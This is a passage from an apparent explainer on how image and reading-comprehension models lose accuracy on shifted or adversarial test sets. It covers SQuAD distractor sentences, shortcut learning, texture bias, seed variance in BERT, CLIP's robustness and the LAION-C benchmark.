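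The effect on people can be just as large. Human scores on SQuAD and on NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles, differ by about ten F1 points. On questions about New York Times articles collected with SQuAD's procedure, human scores were almost the same as on SQuAD. The two comparisons involve different people, so they are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the ten-point gap has more to do with how NewsQA was made than with its use of news articles. A model's drop from SQuAD to NewsQA would include the same effect.

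### Sentences added to mislead

The sentences that Jia and Liang added to SQuAD's passages resemble the question without answering it. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the two researchers built the sentence in four steps:

1. A program altered the question so that the new sentence could not answer it. It replaced nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" became "NBC" and "domestic" became "foreign".
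2. It chose a false answer of the same grammatical type as the true one, in this case "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules turned the altered question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each corrected the grammar, which gave up to five versions. Three others removed any version that was ungrammatical or conflicted with the correct answer.

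AddOneSent tests a model on one of these versions, chosen at random. AddSent tests it on all of them and counts only its worst answer. AddSent therefore selects for each model's own mistakes, much as adversarial filtering does.

The table shows F1 scores on both tests. The scores for the two later models come from Bowman's discussion of the study, and the average for the 16 models on AddOneSent is calculated from their individual scores.

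| | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 models published by 2017, average | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| ReasoNet ensemble (2017), the best of them | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 |
| BERT-Base (2018) | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet-Base (2019) | 89 | 77 | 69 |
| People (majority of three crowdworkers) | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

People lost 13.1 points on AddSent, which looks like a good deal of confusion. Most of it comes from the scoring. Suppose a group of three workers makes a careless mistake on 5% of questions, whatever the passage. If five groups each answer one version of a question, at least one of them will slip on

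1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

of the questions, and AddSent counts the slip. A model gives the same answer every time it sees the same passage, so it makes no careless mistakes of this kind. AddOneSent is therefore the fairer comparison. People lost 3.4 points on it, and the 16 models lost almost 29.

Models and people also differed in their wrong answers. Jia and Liang looked at questions answered correctly before the sentence was added and wrongly afterward. For the four models they studied most closely, 96.6% of these wrong answers came from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% for people.

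The models seem to have relied on matching words. BiDAF more often still answered correctly after the misleading sentence was added when the question repeated part of the original passage. At least four consecutive words of the question appeared in the original passage for 41.5% of the questions it still got right, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong.

Training on such sentences helped only with sentences of the same kind. Retraining raised BiDAF's score on AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. When Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different false answers, the retrained model's score fell to 39.2, not much above the original model's 34.3 on the same test. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence.

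Their most extreme test, AddAny, produced the lowest scores but is the weakest evidence. A program searched for the ten words, grammatical or not, that would most lower a particular model's score. The average score of four models fell from 75.7 to 6.7. But the word sequences that brought one version of BiDAF down to 4.8 left another network, Match-LSTM, at 58.4. Much of the drop therefore came from fitting the words to one model, and nobody tested people on this version.

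### Later models on the same test

None of the 16 models had reached the human baseline on the original passages, but researchers kept citing the study as if it applied to much stronger systems. Bowman's main example is an award-winning 2020 paper by Linzen, which cites Jia and Liang to support a claim about how "current deep learning systems" perform on data unlike their training data.

BERT's and XLNet's scores fell much less than earlier models' when misleading sentences were added. On AddOneSent, the drop was about 31 points for ReasoNet and 12 for XLNet-Base. Bowman concludes that there is no reason to expect current systems to fail in the same way or to the same degree as those of 2017.

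The improvement came largely from better reading in general, without any special defence against misleading sentences. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) tried such a defence on BERT, training it on inputs with small changes computed to mislead it. The model got the study's best scores on both AddSent and AddOneSent, but the paper attributes this mostly to the model's higher score on ordinary questions.

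Miller and colleagues also ran their collection of leaderboard models on these tests. Models scored about 1.5 points higher on the altered passages for each extra point on SQuAD, which supports Bowman's view that the progress was real. However, SQuAD scores predict results on the altered passages less accurately than results on the natural shifts. They account for 73% of the variation on AddSent and 79% on AddOneSent, compared with 89% or more on the four new test sets.

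Bowman's figures don't show whether models that beat the human baseline were still misled by the added sentences, because XLNet-Base scored 89 on SQuAD, below that baseline. The full-sized XLNet scored 95.1. If AddOneSent scores rose with SQuAD scores at the usual rate, it would score about 86 on AddOneSent, a drop of nine points, compared with 3.4 for people. This is only a rough projection, because models' scores vary around the trend.

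Bowman's objection also doesn't apply to the results on natural shifts. XLNet, one of the systems whose progress he says critics overlook, lost 16.0 points on Reddit posts and 13.4 on Amazon reviews, where nobody had tried to mislead it. The critics were wrong to base a claim about the models of 2020 on a study from 2017, but better evidence for part of that claim appeared in 2020. Linzen had described the behaviour of current systems on unfamiliar data as "unpredictable and inconsistent with that of humans". On Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, the models' behaviour was inconsistent with that of humans, but a model's original score predicted its new one fairly well.

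## What a drop shows about the model's ability

On several of the new test sets, models lost far more points than people did, even after researchers corrected for bad labels. This does not by itself show that those models lack the ability the benchmark's makers wanted to measure, such as recognizing objects or understanding a passage. Writers who draw that conclusion usually rely on the theory of shortcut learning.

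### The shortcut argument

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the theory with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In its training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. A network could classify these images by the object's shape, its position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. This network learned to use position, so it did well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the objects appeared elsewhere.

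Applied to a benchmark, the argument runs:

1. More than one rule gives the right answers on the benchmark, because the test items share the training items' regularities.
2. A high score therefore doesn't reveal which rule a model uses.
3. On suitable new data the rules give different answers, and only the intended rule stays right.
4. The model fails on the new data.
5. So the model uses a shortcut, and its high score is no evidence of the ability.

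For SNLI, the classifiers that saw only the hypothesis are good evidence for the first two steps. The third step depends on the new data, which must make a particular shortcut fail while leaving the right answer clear. HANS does this with hypotheses that repeat the premise's words but don't follow from it. Researchers haven't identified a shortcut that fails on Amazon reviews, so the drop on them suggests that SQuAD models learned something specific to their training data but doesn't show what it was.

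A drop in accuracy does not prove that a model relied only on a shortcut. The star-and-moon network did, so its accuracy fell to chance. But SNLI models also used the premise, and they still labeled about 70% of pairs with misleading clues correctly.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend not crediting a network with a higher ability if a simpler process explains its behaviour, a rule adapted from one that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animal experiments. They give the example of rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling colours apart, until researchers discovered that the rats were smelling the paint. The rule is a default assumption, and they don't claim that networks can't acquire such abilities.

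They also recommend tests on which most current models do poorly. That makes sense for researchers with limited time, but it selects tests for their low scores, so a collection of them is poor evidence of how often models fail on new data in general.

### Texture and shape in ImageNet models

The best-known shortcut in ImageNet models is texture, meaning surface patterns such as fur. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2018) tested models' reliance on it with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

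They made 1,280 of these cue conflict images with style transfer, a technique that redraws one image with the surface patterns of another. The source images were photographs of objects and close-ups of textures, and all four networks in the experiment had classified every one correctly. People saw each combined image for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories. The instructions said there was no right or wrong answer.

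The table gives the share of shape answers among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. (A substantial share matched neither.)

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Texture also works well as a shortcut on ImageNet itself. A variant of ResNet-50 that can use only patches of 9×9 pixels, far too small to show an object's outline, reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

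The researchers then redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which removes the link between texture and category. The ordinary ResNet-50 had a top-5 accuracy of 16.4% on these images. A ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79.0%, and its share of shape answers on the cue conflict images was 81%, compared with 22% for the ordinary network. So the network's design allows it to use shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet photographs does little to make it do so. The network trained on redrawn images had a top-1 accuracy of 60.2% on ordinary photographs, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network, though part of that gap must come from never having trained on an ordinary photograph.

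It is less clear how much of the drop on new data comes from texture. The network trained on redrawn images did better than the usual one on almost every distortion except blur, which fits the theory. But in their 2021 laboratory study, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained more strongly against adversarial attacks relied on shape more often and did worse on randomly distorted images. A preference for shape is therefore not enough to make a network robust.

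### Equal scores from different models

If several rules fit the benchmark equally well, the one a model learns may depend on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good scores on in-distribution data. Similarly, many pairs of numbers solve the equation *x* + *y* = 10, and someone who checks only the sum can't tell them apart.

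They contrast this with cases where the shortcut improves the benchmark score. One model for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks reflect the doctors' judgement, so the best-scoring model has to use them, and every copy trained on those photographs should have the same fault. In an underspecified case, a model that used the intended rule would score just as well, but nothing in the training favours it, so copies trained in the same way should differ on new data.

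Researchers can test for this by repeating the training with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI. All started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. The table shows their accuracy on MultiNLI and on the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads. Guessing would score 50% on HANS.

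| | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| All HANS pairs of this kind | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase, as in "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

A study that trained only one copy of BERT could have reported that it never detects a swap of subject and object, or that it usually does, depending on the copy. All 100 copies failed on passive sentences, so that failure did not depend on which copy was tested.

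The copies appear to fall into two groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the more successful copies used the structure of the sentence, while the others treated it roughly as an unordered collection of words. The paper cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, meaning separate regions of weight settings that fit the training data well.

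For ImageNet, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. The table gives average top-1 accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The distortions are at full strength.

| | ImageNet | Pixelated | Low contrast | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% (0.1) | 19.7% (2.4) | 9.1% (0.8) | 25.9% (0.2) |
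| BiT | 86.2% (0.1) | 55.5% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies differed much more on the distorted images than on the originals, and a copy's score on the originals was little help in predicting its score on the distorted ones. But on pixelated images the average ResNet-50 lost 56 points, while the copies typically differed by two or three, so nearly all of the drop was common to every copy. Changing the seed does not produce every model that would score equally well on ImageNet, so such models may differ more than these copies did.

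Some variation between copies is only noise from a finite test set, since a few borderline images can go either way. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separates this noise from real differences. Let *n* be the number of test images and ε*ᵢ* the share of copies that get image *i* wrong. If errors on different images are independent, the variance of the error rate between copies is

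(1/*n*²) × Σ ε*ᵢ*(1 − ε*ᵢ*)

Any variance beyond this suggests that some copies are better than others. Across 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, the real differences had a standard deviation of about 0.03 points on ImageNet, 0.07 on ImageNetV2 and 0.26 on ImageNet-Sketch. So copies of an image model differ more on shifted data, for reasons Jordan calls unknown, but far less than copies of BERT differed on HANS.

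### Telling the explanations apart

A shortcut is only one possible cause of a drop, and several causes can be at work in the same test.

| Explanation | What would support it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The new items are harder | People lose points too | Blurred and noisy photographs |
| The labels are wrong or follow another rule | The drop shrinks when reviewers judge both sets by one standard | About a third of ResNet-50's drop on ImageNetV2 |
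| The model uses a shortcut | Its errors are the ones the shortcut would produce | SQuAD models that took their answer from the added sentence |
| The training set was too narrow | More varied training helps on sources that are still new to the model | Delphi, which trained on six datasets and lost about three points less than SpanBERT on Reddit posts |
| One training run went badly | Other copies do much better | BERT on swapped subjects and objects |

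BiDAF recovered after training on misleading sentences, but probably only by learning a new shortcut, ignoring the last sentence. Its recovery therefore doesn't show that its original training data was too narrow. A gain from extra training is evidence of that only if it also holds on another kind of data.

A human control, which tests people on both the old and the new items, can rule out that the new items are unanswerable, arbitrarily labelled or harder for everyone. When trained people name the objects in ImageNetV2 as accurately as those in the original ImageNet, the new photographs must contain enough information to name them.

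A model's score may drop because its training data was narrower than people's experience. Amazon reviews are out-of-distribution data for a SQuAD model but not for the people who took the test, who have presumably read many reviews. BERT, for example, was pretrained on text from Wikipedia and books. An equal comparison would need a model with wider training, or a task as new to people as it is to the model. Still, narrow training would only explain why the model lacks an ability. The model would still lack it, just as someone who had read only encyclopedias might read reviews badly.

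Equal scores in a human control also don't show that people and models use the same method. The rats and a person with good colour vision would both have found the way out of the maze, but by different methods.

### Competence and performance

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that a failure can hide an ability. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do with it on a given occasion. Infants, for example, stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, so they apparently know that objects fall. They seem to drop their toys only because they lack control of their hands.

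Allowing for such limits can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees don't have the vocal tract to speak English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar.

Firestone wants comparisons with machines to meet the same standard and gives three ways to do it:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Adversarial attacks can make a network call a cat a dog with changes too small for people to see. When researchers required the changes to work through a model of the human retina, the altered cats looked like dogs to people too, at least at a glance.
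- **Give people the machine's limits.** Networks label some meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd. But a network has to pick a label from its list. People who had to choose from the same labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
- **Fit the task to each.** People recognize an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks below a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Networks declined gradually on the same patches, but they collapsed in the same way on patches chosen for networks.

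Some failures remain after such allowances. Nine convolutional networks stayed at or near chance at judging whether two abstract shapes were the same, which is trivial for people. The networks and the people chose between the same two answers, and eyesight could not explain the difference in performance.

*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of a related bias, scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do, which Buckner calls "anthropofabulation." The models' drops were smaller, but did not disappear, on multi-label accuracy for ImageNet and F1 for SQuAD, two measures consistent with these warnings.

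Firestone also thinks the texture experiments show that the networks could have classified by shape all along and didn't do so until their training required it. But the infants needed no lessons between dropping the toy and watching the floating object, whereas ResNet-50 gave mostly shape answers only after training on a new set of images. That result shows that the design can learn to rely on shape, but not that the network trained on ordinary photographs already had this ability and couldn't express it.

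The 100 copies of BERT are also a problem for this defence. A limit on performance, such as the form of the input or the choice of answers, would have affected all of them alike. One copy got none of the swapped sentences right and another got 66% right, so the copies must have learned different things. The distinction between competence and performance matters less to someone who only wants to predict a model's score on new data, because a hidden competence doesn't raise the score.

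### Disputed images

A model and a person can be equally accurate on ordinary photographs and still disagree about unusual ones. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for such disagreements between people and robust classifiers, which are networks trained to withstand adversarial attacks.

A search program adjusted an image generator's input until two classifiers confidently gave the resulting image different labels, such as "lion" and "garbage truck". This produced 1,008 images from eight categories. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people per image. The table shows how often each predictor matched an individual person's choice.

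| Predictor | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Four classifiers, on images made to divide them from one another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four, on images made to divide two of the others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers | 60.7% to 73.2% |
| One other person | 81.3% |
| The majority of the nine other people, on the images in the first row | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The figures in the first row are weaker evidence against the classifiers than they seem. On each of these images, the two classifiers give opposite answers and the person has to agree with one of them, so the average over the four classifiers must be about 50%, regardless of their ability. One classifier could still have matched people much more often than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose judgements followed one classifier, that classifier matched 85.5% to 87.9% of their choices. In the real data,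 no classifier stood out, even on images where all ten people agreed.

The 17 other classifiers are better evidence of a general gap because they were not used to make the images. On average, they agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, 14 percentage points less often than another person did. Among these 17, the classifiers that were more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs did not tend to agree more with people, though a group this small would reveal only a strong relationship.

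These images have no correct answer, so the study measures agreement, not ability. The search targeted only the classifiers. Individual people are hard to target this way, so they may have similar quirks that the experiment could not reveal. The four classifiers scored only 71% to 80% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, well below the best models. Reznik and colleagues had one trained copy of each, so they couldn't tell how much of the disagreement came from a network's design and how much from a single training run.

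## Whether models trained on web-scale data still drop

Most of the image models that lost so much accuracy on new data were trained on ImageNet's training set. Since 2021, researchers have increasingly used web-scale models, which are trained on hundreds of millions of images from the web. These models lose far fewer points on several of the new ImageNet test sets. But the web also contains many sketches, pictures of toys and blurred snapshots, so researchers disagree about whether the models handle unfamiliar images better or just saw more images like the test images during training.

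### CLIP and a ResNet with the same ImageNet score

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, after training it on 400 million images together with the text that accompanied them on the web. In training, as OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement explains, the model had to work out which of 32,768 snippets of text belonged to each image. To use CLIP as a classifier, a researcher writes a description of each category, such as "a photo of a banana", and the model turns the image and every description into lists of numbers. If *x* is the image's list and *t*ₖ is the list for category *k*,

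probability of *k* = exp(cos(*x*, *t*ₖ) / γ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(*x*, *t*ⱼ) / γ)

Here cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, and γ, which is learned in training, sets how strongly the model favours the best match. CLIP therefore works zero-shot on ImageNet, meaning that it needs the category names but none of the 1.28 million labelled training photographs.

OpenAI compared its best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy. The table gives top-1 accuracy for both. The last column shows how CLIP's accuracy changed when OpenAI trained a simple classifier on CLIP's features for ImageNet's photographs, without changing the rest of the model.

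| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | CLIP's change after training on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | +9.2 points |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | −4.7 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | −2.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | −1.9 |

CLIP drops 6.1 points on ImageNetV2, about half of the ResNet's 11.9. On ImageNet-Sketch, CLIP drops 16 points and the ResNet drops 51. Both sets cover all 1,000 ImageNet categories, so their scores are directly comparable with the ImageNet score.

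CLIP scores higher on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, but both sets use only 200 categories, and choosing among 200 is easier than choosing among 1,000, so the higher scores don't show that the drop has reversed. Ordinary classifiers score 90% or more on standard photographs of ImageNet-A's categories, so CLIP's 77.1% on ImageNet-A probably still represents a drop of many points. The 74-point lead over the ResNet-101 on ImageNet-A also overstates CLIP's advantage, because the photographs were chosen for having fooled a ResNet-50, a closely related model. CLIP's leads of 40 points on ObjectNet and 35 on ImageNet-Sketch are better evidence, since those images weren't chosen because a network had misclassified them.

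#### What training on ImageNet did to the gains

OpenAI suspected that earlier models "cheat" by optimizing only for the benchmark, like a student who studies only past exam questions. It tested this with the classifier trained on ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, which OpenAI's researchers equate with about three years of progress, while average accuracy on seven natural shifts fell slightly. CLIP's drop on ImageNet-Sketch grew from 16 to 28 points, and its drop on ImageNetV2 grew from 6.1 to 9.5.

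Accuracy improved on only one of the five new sets, ImageNetV2, which copied ImageNet's collection procedure. CLIP therefore seems to have learned something that holds for photographs collected that way and for few others. With more labelled examples per category, CLIP's effective robustness fell steadily, until the fully trained version was no better on this measure than the best earlier models.

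This partly supports OpenAI's suspicion. After training on ImageNet, CLIP still classified about 57% of the sketches correctly, more than twice as many as ResNet-101. If training on the benchmark fully explained ResNet-101's low score, the same training should have lowered CLIP's score much more. Much of the difference must come from what CLIP learned before it was trained on ImageNet.

OpenAI trained only a classifier on top of CLIP, and its researchers didn't know whether retraining the whole network would have the same effect. They also cautioned that a zero-shot model can still use shortcuts if those shortcuts hold in both the web data and the test.

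This result makes CLIP weak evidence against the claim about superhuman models. Zero-shot CLIP had small drops but an unremarkable ImageNet score. After training on ImageNet, it matched the best score of 2018, but its drops were large.

### Smaller CLIP models and later measurements

The scores in the table above come from the largest CLIP model. Smaller CLIP models, which researchers use more often because they take less compute to run, show larger drops. In the table below, the number at the end of each model's name is the width in pixels of the patches it divides an image into, so ViT-B/16 processes images in finer detail than ViT-B/32.

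| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI's data | 63.4% | 56.0% | 42.3% | 69.2% | 31.4% | 44.1% |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 62.9% | 55.1% | 49.4% | 73.5% | 21.6% | 43.9% |
| ViT-B/16, measured in 2026 | 66.7% | 60.9% | 46.1% | 74.0% | 47.9% | – |
| ViT-B/16 with TPS, 2026 | 70.3% | 64.0% | 50.3% | 79.3% | 58.4% | – |
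| Largest CLIP model, 2021 | 76.2% | 70.1% | 60.2% | 88.9% | 77.1% | 72.3% |

The models in the first two rows are the same kind of network and have almost the same ImageNet score. The only large difference is that one was trained on OpenAI's private collection and the other on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. The LAION model scores seven points higher on sketches and ten points lower on ImageNet-A. The original score therefore predicts the new scores much less well for models trained on different data than it did for networks all trained on ImageNet.

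The 2026 figures come from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, who tested more than 20 ways of adjusting CLIP while it is in use. TPS, which had the highest average on the four natural shifts, makes many altered copies of each test image, such as random crops, and keeps the ones on which CLIP is confident. It then shifts the lists of numbers for the category descriptions so that CLIP's answers on these copies become more certain. No labels are necessary. TPS gained 3.6 points on ImageNet itself and 5.8 on average across the four shifted sets, so the average drop shrank from 9.5 to 7.3 points. (Both averages are too low as estimates of the true drop, because two of the four sets have only 200 categories.)

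Most of the improvement from such methods seems to come from running the model on several copies of an image. Huang and colleagues found that adding more copies helped more than adjusting the model further, and that simply taking a vote among the model's confident predictions on those copies did almost as well as TPS on ImageNet-A.

On the distorted images of ImageNet-C, however, CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 25.5%, 41 points below its ImageNet score, and the best of the methods raised this only to 30.9%. Two methods that had improved accuracy on ImageNet-A lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C to below 5%. One of them, R-TPT, was meant to make CLIP resist adversarial attacks, so here too resistance to one kind of change did not carry over to another.

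These scores are all from a 2021 model. Volkov and colleagues ran a much newer system, GPT-5.4, on the shifted sets, but only to look for wrong labels, so their results don't measure how much its score drops.

### Near-copies, styles and variety

CLIP's results have two main explanations. One is that varied training data teaches a model features that work on many kinds of image. The other is that web data contains images much like those in the test sets, so ImageNet-Sketch is out-of-distribution for a ResNet but not for CLIP.

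Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the second explanation. They begin from a 2022 study by Fang and colleagues, which by their account compared possible sources of CLIP's robustness, including its training on text and its training data, and found that the data played a key role. That finding leaves open which property of the data matters. Adding data sources does not necessarily make a model more robust. In another 2022 study they cite, Nguyen and colleagues found that the robustness of a model trained on a mixture of two sources fell roughly between that of models trained on each source alone.

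Models trained on web-scale data may do better on out-of-distribution test sets partly because their training data contains similar images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used a CLIP model to measure image similarity and find the closest training image for each test image. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were both closer to LAION than to ImageNet's training set. A LAION-trained model classified 35% of the sketches correctly when LAION contained nothing much like them, and up to 69% when it contained a near-copy.

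A correlation of this kind doesn't settle the matter, because common objects may be both easier to recognize and more frequent on the web. So they removed images and trained CLIP again:

1. They took about 200 million LAION images and added ImageNet's training photographs.
2. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training photograph and noted the similarity.
3. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that.
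4. They trained a new CLIP model on the rest, which was now no closer to the test set than ImageNet is.

| Images deleted | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| 8.3 million close to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| 5.7 million close to ImageNet-R | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| 12.4 million close to any of six test sets | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

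Deleting the training images most similar to ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test by 5.4 points. Based on the trend among ordinary ImageNet models, one with the same ImageNet score as CLIP would get only about 14% of the sketches right. CLIP trained on all the images scores about 36 points higher than that, so the most similar images account for roughly 15% of its lead. For ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, there were few such images to delete, and deleting them made little difference.

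This rules out near-copies as the main cause, but it doesn't show that CLIP can handle a style it has never seen, because many other sketches remained in the training data. For a test sketch of a dog, the procedure removed the most similar dog sketches but left sketches of cats and chairs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that they had no reliable way to decide which images count as sketches. It is unclear, for example, whether a tattoo counts, or a small drawing on a mug in a photograph.

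*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, attempted that harder separation. They extracted about 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, such as drawings, from LAION. They trained one CLIP model on only the natural images and another on a random LAION sample of the same size, an estimated 8% to 14% of which were renditions. They compared the two using a score on which 1.0 means equal performance. The model trained only on natural images scored about 1.0 or more on natural test sets, but about 0.4 on most sets of renditions. At 0.4, it would get about 18% right where the model trained on the random sample got 45%.

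The two experiments are consistent. CLIP doesn't need the sketches most similar to the test images, but it loses more than half of its accuracy on renditions if it has seen none. A tenth of the training data was apparently enough to teach it the style. The sceptics are therefore largely right that ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch no longer test how a model copes with an unfamiliar style. A person who has grown up with cartoons has the same advantage as CLIP, so only the ResNet lacked it in that comparison.

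Neither experiment explains the results on ObjectNet. Its photographs date from after OpenAI assembled CLIP's training data, so CLIP can't have been trained on copies of them, and they are no more similar to LAION's images than to ImageNet's. The most likely explanation is some kind of variety in the training data, though nobody has isolated which kind. Quantity alone evidently wasn't the reason, since Mayilvahanan and colleagues could delete the half of their LAION images that were least like the test images without any loss of accuracy.

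CLIP could do badly on images unlike those in its training data. OpenAI reports that it correctly identified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, an old and easy benchmark, compared with 99.75% for people.

### LAION-C: distortions meant to be new to web-scale models

If web data contains every familiar style and distortion, a test of unfamiliar images has to use something that rarely appears on the web. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six artificial distortions, each at five strengths. They grouped 285 of ImageNet's categories into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and tool, and used 273 ImageNet validation photographs for each group. Applying every distortion to each photograph at all five strengths gives 131,040 images.

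The LAION-C paper gives three kinds of evidence that its distortions are new. First, it was easy to find LAION images that resembled ImageNet-C's noise, blur and fog. Second, the FID, a standard measure of the distance between image collections, is about 70 between LAION-C and LAION, compared with about 40 between ImageNet-C and LAION. Third, models do worse on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. If low scores are used to prove that images are out-of-distribution, they can't also count as a finding about how models handle such images.

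Nineteen students took the test in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, more than ten times as long as in Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 study, then had two seconds to pick one of 16 icons. Students earned a bonus for high scores. Li and colleagues also tested 58 vision models and two multimodal language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five strengths. EVA-02 and EVA-G are large vision models trained on tens of millions of images.

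| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-02 | EVA-G | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: tiles replaced by other pictures of similar colour | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 28.0 |
| Vertical lines: image redrawn in short strokes | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 18.8 |
| Glitched: regions and colours shifted sideways | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 20.8 |
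| Luminance checkerboard: squares made lighter or darker | 53.1 | 63.4 | 93.6 | 97.2 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 23.4 |
| Geometric shapes laid over the image | 34.3 | 40.4 | 76.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 21.2 |
| Stickers: patches of other photographs | 29.1 | 35.7 | 40.6 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 7.0 |
| Average | 47.0 | 55.2 | 66.8 | 67.5 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 19.9 |

Models trained on web-scale data still do much worse on the distorted images in LAION-C. ViT-H, a large vision transformer, scored 99.8% on undistorted images from the same 16 categories and 57.3% on LAION-C. But Li and colleagues report that the best models now match or outperform people, whereas people used to outperform models. The older ResNet-50 does worse than even the average person on every distortion.

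That conclusion holds better for some distortions than for others. On the mosaic, line and glitch images, which destroy texture and outlines, EVA-02 averages 63.3%, about the same as the best people (64.0%) and above the average person (55.1%). Nearly all of the models' overall lead comes from the other three distortions.

#### Weak points in the comparison

The overall "best person" figure of 55.2% combines the best scores from different people. Each participant saw 600 images with two of the six distortions, so about six people took each part of the test. A score based on 300 images also has a margin of error of five to six points, so the small differences in the first three rows are uncertain.

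The results for shapes and stickers need careful interpretation. At the highest strength, these cover more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suggest that some models then classify the image from the background still visible. A model that labels an image "boat" because water shows between the stickers is using a shortcut, which raises its score above that of people. Covered images may also be less new to EVA than they seem, because its training included filling in hidden parts of pictures.

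The paper's figures for these two distortions disagree as well. One table gives ViT-H 64.4% on geometric shapes and 24.6% on stickers. Another lists its scores at each strength, which average about 12% and 45%. The first pair of scores puts ViT-H's overall average at 57.3%, above the best people's 55.2%, while the second puts it at about 52%, below theirs. EVA-G's 12-point lead is too large to depend on this discrepancy, provided its scores are correct. Even without the two disputed distortions, both EVA models stay ahead of the best people on average because of their checkerboard scores.

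Even so, a model can learn to classify these images. When Li and colleagues trained ViT-H on 336,000 images with the same six distortions, its average score rose to about 88%, though they doubt that it learned to see the images as people do. On the ordinary test, the mistakes of people and models also overlapped only modestly, with an error consistency below 0.5 for every model.

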